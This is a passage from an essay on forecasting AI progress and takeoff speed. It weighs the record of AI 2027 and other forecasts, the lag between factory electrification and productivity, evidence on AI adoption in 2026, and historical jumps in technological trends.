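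Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from a survey and found the median about right on most of the AI tests. The forecasters expected AI to reach 88 percent by year's end on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best score was 81 percent. But they predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned.

The most famous individual success is the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo posted in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that a reader who missed the date could mistake it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who are on the other side of the debate, also call the technical predictions "eerily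 accurate". They judge that the predictions about society mostly got even the direction wrong, and report that Kokotajlo conceded this. His success is therefore a reason to trust his forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but much less of a reason to trust his forecasts of how the world will respond.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a mathematical model alongside *AI 2027* to estimate when a company would have a superhuman coder. One version of the model extended METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes 50 percent of the time. The model used a stricter threshold of 80 percent.

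In June 2025 a writer known as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied at length that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The main dispute is about the shape of the growth curve. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time. The model gave 45 percent weight to faster growth, in which each doubling is shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the last, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, about 3.6 months and so on. The infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. That date doesn't depend on the starting level, so an AI that could manage only a millionth of a second of human work today would get there at the same time as one that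 could manage a week.

titotal thought that the authors had given far too little reason to expect such a curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that their reasoning was underdeveloped, but say they should have given this kind of growth more weight, not less. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if AI ever becomes that capable, growth must outrun an ordinary exponential at some point. They also argue that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI that has learned those skills for one-year tasks has learned much of what it needs for two-year tasks.

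These are reasons to expect an upward bend eventually, but they don't establish that it will come before 2030. Past data can't settle this either, because curves that fit it can lead to very different futures. titotal drew several such curves, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agree with this part of the critique. We can only tell the curves apart with later measurements, once they have diverged enough.

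Some of the problems were plain mistakes, which Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected after titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found them. They paid each critic $500 and made a few small improvements of their own. Together, the corrections and improvements moved the median date for a superhuman coder, on Lifland's assumptions, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

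Correcting the model's mistakes moved its forecast by more than two years, so it was much weaker support for 2027 than its detailed graphs suggested. But outsiders could find those mistakes because the forecasters had published their code and the numbers they assumed, so Barnett and colleagues' complaint about theories too vague to be proven wrong doesn't apply to this model.

titotal also warned people against basing life decisions on such models. Lifland's reply is that they can't avoid the question. Someone who spends three years and a lot of money on law school is betting that lawyers will still have work for long enough to repay it, whether or not they write down a probability. That is a good argument for making an estimate, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable.

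### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to compare with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) did so in February. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
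| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the group estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. That figure gives equal weight to categories such as revenue and compute. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, because seven of the fifteen were about compute, where the scenario was mostly on schedule. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. But it counted the chapter set in mid-2026 as more of a miss, because China's government had not, as far as anyone could tell, merged the country's AI projects into one. The group is grading its own forecasts, but it publishes the individual scores, so others can recalculate the averages.

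Progress was slowest, at 17 percent of the forecast pace, on the measure closest to the feedback loop, AI's contribution to the speed of AI research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that the figure was low mainly because the group had changed its mind about the starting point. In an invented example, a scenario assumes that AI already speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 and will reach 1.5 a year later. New evidence then suggests that the factor was really 1.05 at the start and is 1.25 at the end of the year. Measured from the assumed start, the factor has risen by 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17 percent. Measured from the revised start, it has risen by 0.2, or two thirds of the expected amount.

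So the low score means that in early 2025 the forecasters overestimated how much AI was already helping, not that AI's contribution has barely grown. Their case for takeoff depends on this quantity, which is also hard to measure. The August update cites a METR study that found a coding speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their speedup at about 4.

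Kokotajlo's latest reasoning at least produces checkable figures. He estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies. He expects the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, to double every five months, and he thinks coding will be fully automated when the speedup reaches about 20. Starting from 2, the speedup would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 20 after about 21, in the spring of 2028. If AI still only doubles the speed of coding at the end of 2027, he will have been badly wrong.

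Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He publishes each new date with his reasons, and anyone can still judge him by the old one. A critic could call these changes a way of never being wrong, but they are quite different from claiming after the fact that his theory had allowed for the result all along.

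### How much a good record shows

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to keep improving at its recent pace, and another expects the same until 2028 and explosive progress after that. They make the same predictions for 2026. If those predictions come true, both forecasters deserve more trust than people who expected AI to stall. But the result won't show which of them is right about what happens after 2028, because it was equally likely under both views.

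Most of the successes so far are of this kind. Olympiad medals, test scores and revenue show how capable AI has become, but a forecaster can predict them correctly by extending trends, without any view on whether AI's gains will feed back into further gains. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay series of the same name by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, grades several of his claims after two years. But it leaves open whether AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and it marks his forecast of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 as "pending".

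Accurate forecasters might still have better judgement about questions that nobody can check yet. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, than people who did badly. The tournament didn't directly test takeoff forecasts, because its long-term questions were about catastrophes and only a few of its short-term ones concerned AI. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which may provide better evidence. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it looks forward to finding out who was most accurate about AI's programming skills and what those people believe about other topics.

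The record counts most against people who doubt fast takeoff because they think AI is advancing slowly. They have often been wrong about what AI could do, so they should be less confident about what it can't do next. The record counts much less against someone who expects rapid AI progress but doubts that it will feed on itself. Testing that doubt requires evidence from that feedback loop, and even the AI Futures Project wrote in February that the data available by the end of 2026 would probably not settle whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

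### The panel of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected in April and May. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates depend heavily on the question the panel was asked, which people often leave out when they repeat such forecasts.

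The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90 percent of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened.

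The median probability that the event would ever occur was 80 percent in both groups. Assuming it does occur, the median expert put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75 percent chance on 2065 or earlier. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80 percent gives a rough overall forecast of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance does not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

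The panelists were also predicting what other panelists would say, which isn't quite the same as predicting what AI will do. The institute had already corrected an earlier report over a question of this type, after critics including titotal pointed out a mistake, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The report's figure of 23 percent for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 was the share of panelists whom the experts expected to choose "rapid" as the best description when the time came, but it had looked like the probability of that scenario.

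These dates suggest that most of the panel doesn't expect AI to surpass professionals within a few years, as it does in *AI 2027*. But they are forecasts of when AI will reach a demanding standard, not of how fast takeoff will be. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 and a takeoff lasting a month. AI also came close to the panel's short-term forecasts before the survey closed. When it opened, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

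The panel also rated how much AI would matter by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance to an effect on the scale of electricity, 24 percent to one on the scale of agriculture and 11 percent to one comparable to the rise of humans. Both experts and superforecasters had raised their ratings since the summer of 2025, but the experts still thought electricity the most likely comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster discussing self-driving cars compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected the cars to spread slowly, city by city, as companies dealt with one set of regulations after another.

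## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to change the economy?

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but American factories gained little extra output from it until the 1920s. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for economic growth. People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy now use the delay in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, cite the electrification of factories to show how slowly organisations change.

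### From shafts to wires

David asked his readers to imagine an observer in 1900, when Edison's light bulb was about as old as the first microprocessor was to them. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The observer could easily have concluded from such limited use that electricity was overrated.

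Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced what happened inside the factories over the next thirty years:

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Part of the delay is arithmetic. David (2000) notes in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has spread halfway. But the bigger change was in how factories used electric motors. Motors took over slightly more of the work between 1909 and 1919 than in the following decade, yet output per hour rose six times as much in the later decade.

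In an 1880s factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned from morning to night, even when few machines were running. If a shaft or the engine broke, work stopped in a whole room or the whole building. Owners also had to line up the machines with the shafts, even if that meant workers had to carry materials back and forth.

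The first factories to install large electric motors kept all of this and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor in the basement turned the old shafts for 1,200 looms. Other owners used group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of the product, so even the largest typical saving was about 0.75 percent of total cost.

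The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts in the way, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move heavy parts with overhead cranes. Workers had better light and could control the speed of their machines more precisely. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Output often rose by 20 to 30 percent or more, he said, with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. Those manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so their results were probably better than average, but the gains were far larger than anything they could have saved on coal.

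Engineers were already discussing unit drive in the 1890s, but it took another generation to spread, partly because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Toolmakers were also still building most of their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products. Many owners had old factories that still worked, and it made no financial sense to tear them down. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when power from the regional utilities became much cheaper. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build single-storey factories designed for electricity.

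Total factor productivity, which measures output against labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices, and David and Wright think that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, reports that he could link about half of the acceleration to electric motors on the factory floor.

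### Steam, computers and shorter delays

Steam took even longer. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that steam added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's invention. Much of that delay was technical, because steam only fulfilled its potential once high-pressure engines came in after 1850. Electricity's delay had more to do with buildings and organisation.

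The economist Robert Solow noticed the delay with computers while it was happening. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote in 1987. The statistics then got worse, and David cites official estimates that total factor productivity in American business grew by only 0.11 percent a year between 1988 and 1996. But Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that by 1998 the United States was well into a productivity boom driven by information technology. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared computing with steam and electricity and found that computing's contribution to growth was already fairly large before 1995. He suggests that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

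The main effect on productivity came roughly a hundred years after Watt's engine, forty years after Edison's first power station and twenty-five years after the microprocessor. The delays seem to be getting shorter, though the last one would be about fifty years if we counted from the first electronic computers.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries also adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention than older ones. Their 2010 paper "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. That delay doesn't include the additional time firms took to reorganise.

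If the delay shrank again by about as much as it did between steam and electricity or between electricity and computing, it would last 10 to 16 years. Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that would put AI's main effect on productivity between 2032 and 2038. Three cases with loosely chosen starting dates can't support a real forecast, and David warned against using his analogy to make one. He used it to argue that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. He didn't think it could predict when they would raise productivity, or even guarantee that they would, since much of what firms spend on a new technology goes to approaches that fail.

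### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can also make the early years of a new technology look less productive than they are, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in their 2021 paper "The Productivity J-Curve". When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, it spends money and working hours on new procedures, training and software. The statistics count the hours but miss most of what they produce, because the accounts don't record a better way of organising work as an asset.

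A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It takes five of them off production to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5 percent, although those five people are building something valuable. Two years later the redesign is finished, and the same 100 workers make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 21 percent above its low point but only 15 percent above where it started. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

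Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investments linked to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity in 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, has applied their productivity J-curve to AI. The curve is hard to use for prediction because a technology that never raises productivity also starts with a dip. Weak productivity figures in the first few years are therefore a poor guide to how large the eventual effect will be.

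### Four speed limits

This history is the basis for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that each stage of AI progress has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an example of each stage and of what slows it down:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
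| Products | An AI code editor | A model can be capable without being reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions, so someone still has to build a product that does legal work reliably. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and firms and courts have to change their rules.

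Using a technology also affects how fast it improves. Self-driving cars got better by driving, because each improvement let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself, improved through a similar loop in hours. The cars took more than two decades, because their developers couldn't put unsafe cars on the roads to gather data faster.

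Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety concerns slow adoption comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individual people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will suffer abuse. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none seemed to use modern ones. A sepsis predictor from the medical software company Epic shows why organisations are careful. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

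### Adoption without permission

The AI Futures Project answered in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that this evidence covers only the most cautious users. To adopt a sepsis predictor, a hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can ask ChatGPT for a second opinion without any of these steps. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many people use it against their employer's policy. On this view, the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads, and hospital committees won't be able to stop them.

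The group also argues that AI fits into existing work more easily than earlier machines did, because it resembles a person in some ways. A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. If that remains true as AI improves, it could remove the obstacle that delayed factory electrification, which was that people had to redesign the floor plan and train the staff. An AI that could do a whole office job could join a firm much as a new employee does, through email and shared documents, and could do much of the reorganising itself.

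Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI differs from using it effectively. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which means it spread faster at first than personal computers did. But most people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saved people about a quarter of the time they spent using it. Personal computers were also much more expensive, so the comparison overstates how impressive AI's early spread was.

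The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair, but Amazon changed retailing by building warehouses and delivery networks to fill the orders people place in those minutes. The doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may make a better decision, but still sees patients one at a time in the same hospital under the same rules. So far, this use of AI is closer to the motor in the Taftville basement than to the redesigned factory.

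Radiology shows how much a job can differ from the tasks that AI performs well. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that the field will grow for decades, even though nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

The AI Futures Project is right that access no longer depends on committees, and earlier technologies offer no close parallel. A factory hand in 1900, for example, couldn't bring an electric motor to work. But most of the group's examples are of people asking AI for help, while its argument depends on AI taking over whole jobs. The group also accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially those that require building robots and refitting factories.

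It isn't clear whether offices will be easier to redesign than factories. Offices have no shafts to tear out, so firms could reorganise sooner. But old factories eventually wore out, and their owners could change the design when they replaced them. David noted in 1990 that a firm's procedures and data don't wear out, so nothing forces the firm to rebuild them.

### Use and productivity in 2026

Recent surveys show the same gap between access and effective use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected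 it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 percent a year.

According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before companies released their later 2026 models. But later studies found similar results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and reported in May that adoption was "widespread but shallow", with most firms mainly paying for subscriptions. The typical firm had bought little new equipment, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work done by June, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

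Economists disagree about whether AI's productivity gains have started to appear in national statistics. A Stanford AI expert thinks they have, and that the economy is now on the rising part of the J-curve (Ma, February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo and colleagues accept that productivity growth has risen in recent years but attribute most of the rise to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

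In July, Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that US output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 (Feng 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*). That adds up to about 14 percent, and he thought AI might account for half a percentage point of that total. He said some firms had become less productive for now because they were paying people to work out how to use AI, most had yet to use it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent had learned to use it well and gained a lot.

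Furman expects the other firms to catch up. He thinks they would gain even if AI models stopped improving, because firms use only a small part of what today's models can do. His preferred forecast is that productivity growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, so output per hour would double in 28 years instead of 47. He says some people in Silicon Valley expect 10 percent a year, which would double it in about seven. The growth he forecasts would make AI one of the most valuable technologies of the past century, but it is far below what a fast takeoff in economic output would require.

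These productivity figures are separate from the much larger sums that companies are investing. A data centre counts as investment when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever raises productivity. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of US GDP. He estimated in November, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Adding the boom in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to 0.6 percent. The estimate excludes productivity gains because he considers the signs of them so far "debatable and not large".

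Investors expect much more. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the AI buildout will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the railway boom. But the spending reflects what investors hope to earn from AI, and they can be wrong.

### Inside the laboratory

The history of electricity, steam and computing is good evidence that today's AI will take years to have its full effect on the economy. The delay will probably be longest where firms need new buildings or governments need new laws. How far this history applies to much more capable AI depends partly on whether electricity is the right comparison.

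This history is much weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve inside the companies that build it. Factory electrification was slow because thousands of owners had to replace buildings, buy new machines and wait for cheap power. An AI company is a single organisation with expert users, and it can put a new model to work on its own research without asking a regulator or a customer. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own scenario, in which AI companies, the government and the military are the users who matter most. The group adds that if a company reached superintelligence this way, it could use the system to help overcome the obstacles to adoption outside.

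Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept the distinction, since their argument is about deployment. They also doubt that AI methods will improve extremely fast, but for reasons unrelated to factories, such as researchers' habit of following fashion. Neural networks, which today's AI is built on, were out of fashion for decades. So someone can accept all of this history and still expect AI research to speed up enormously.

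Slow diffusion could still hold back AI research if AI needs real-world experience to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does. They argue that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did. They add that new knowledge in medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which society won't and shouldn't let expand quickly. The AI Futures Project answers that the cars needed two decades because they learned inefficiently. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less driving data. The group expects AI research to produce such systems, but the spread of earlier technologies can't confirm that prediction.

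Learning from experience matters less for work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, than for running drug trials or a business. Much of AI research is writing code and running experiments in a company's own data centres, where the main limits are computing power and good ideas rather than customers' habits.

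## Has technology ever jumped or accelerated as much as takeoff forecasts require?

The slow spread of electricity is weak evidence about how fast a technology itself can improve. Records of technical progress and of world economic growth over thousands of years are better evidence. Forecasters search these records for discontinuities, or jumps, which are single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. They also search for accelerations, in which the rate of progress rises and stays higher. The rarer both have been, the stronger Williams's case for starting out sceptical of fast takeoff.

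### Measuring a jump in years

The largest search for jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts last updated substantially in 2020. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about 90 suggestions from friends, a question on Quora, a prize for good examples and image searches for abrupt graphs. They then looked for usable data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

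AI Impacts measures a jump by working out how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress, then subtracting the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously departs from it.

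The example is about the size of what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a century of technological progress in a few years. But it counts as one big jump only because nobody measured in between. If someone had measured every year and found a gain of 40 units each time, the first two measurements would each have been jumps of about 19 years. After two jumps in a row, the researchers would normally treat the faster rate as the new trend and find no more jumps. A takeoff could therefore appear as a jump when measurements are sparse and as an acceleration when they are frequent.

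When progress compounds, the calculation uses doublings. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports that chemical explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, or 2,250 times as powerful as the best earlier explosive. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken around 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. With other assumptions about the earlier trend, the answer is still more than 3,000 years.

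Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Seven of them were:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
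| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | about 400 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 years |

The others were an Egyptian pyramid, the second transatlantic cable and the George Washington Bridge.

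### A rough base rate

About 32 percent of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers looked for trends with jumps, so this figure doesn't show how common such jumps are across all technologies. AI Impacts says it can at best give an upper limit for trends in general.

The rate per year is also uncertain. On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would give any one trend about a 1 percent chance in a decade. But some records include thousands of years of poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800. The modern rate could therefore be higher than the average, even though the choice of trends pushes the average up. We can safely conclude only that century-sized jumps are rare but do happen. Grace found them more common than she had expected.

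A forecaster also has to decide which measure matters, because the same invention can be a jump on one measure but not on another. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the holds and lost money on it for years. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for all other trends.

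Nuclear weapons are the most important example. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton, not counting the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. An advance worth about 7,000 years of progress may therefore not have made explosive power any cheaper at first. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost of killing people by nuclear bombing and by firebombing, and finds that nuclear weapons were competitive during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950.

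AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers one explanation, which is that people work hardest on the measures they care about most and find many small improvements, so those measures rise smoothly. If so, the intense competition among AI companies to make their systems more capable is a reason to expect steady progress. The two AI trends in the collection were smooth. Chess programs never jumped ahead by as much as ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short earlier trend. But these are only two trends, and both predate today's language models.

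However, some jumps happen because a steadily improving technology crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes got faster for sixteen years before one could fly the whole distance, so all of that progress entered the record for the crossing at once. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, which Grace thinks anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted.

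AI research might have such a threshold. An AI that can do most of a researcher's job may still need a person at every stage, while a slightly better one may not. AI's contribution to research could then rise suddenly after years of steady improvement in the underlying skills. If so, forecasters should track those skills and work out where the threshold lies, as they could have done with rockets.

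The jump in explosive power is not a precedent for a runaway feedback loop, even though people who expect a fast takeoff often mention nuclear weapons. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy is about the moment when a pile of uranium goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. Nuclear weapons have so much more energy than TNT because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and the chain reaction doesn't seem to explain the difference. So the 7,000-year jump shows only that a new physical process can be far more powerful than an old one.

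Grace also noticed that jumps and accelerations tend to occur together. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year, and after the new ceramics it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

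### Has growth been speeding up for ten thousand years?

In a famous 1960 forecast, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, explains that they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past population and found that growth was accelerating. On such a curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before that date. The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, so it would have been doubling every 5 years by 2016 and every 6 months by the end of 2025. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The day was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five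 and a half years either way.

The curve fit two thousand years of population data and kept matching the real population for about thirty years after publication, but it failed in the 1990s, so even a long record of accuracy didn't make it safe to extend.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, similarly modeled the total output of the world economy from 10,000 BCE to 2019, adding random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. In his model, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't believe this literally. He points out that inventions take time to spread and that growth can use up natural resources, and in one version of the model the boom turns into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

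These curves arise because everyone can use an idea at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same design as the first. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, and its output is the two multiplied together. If people invest enough to double both, output rises from 1 to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input goes from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grew fourfold in the first round and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each time.

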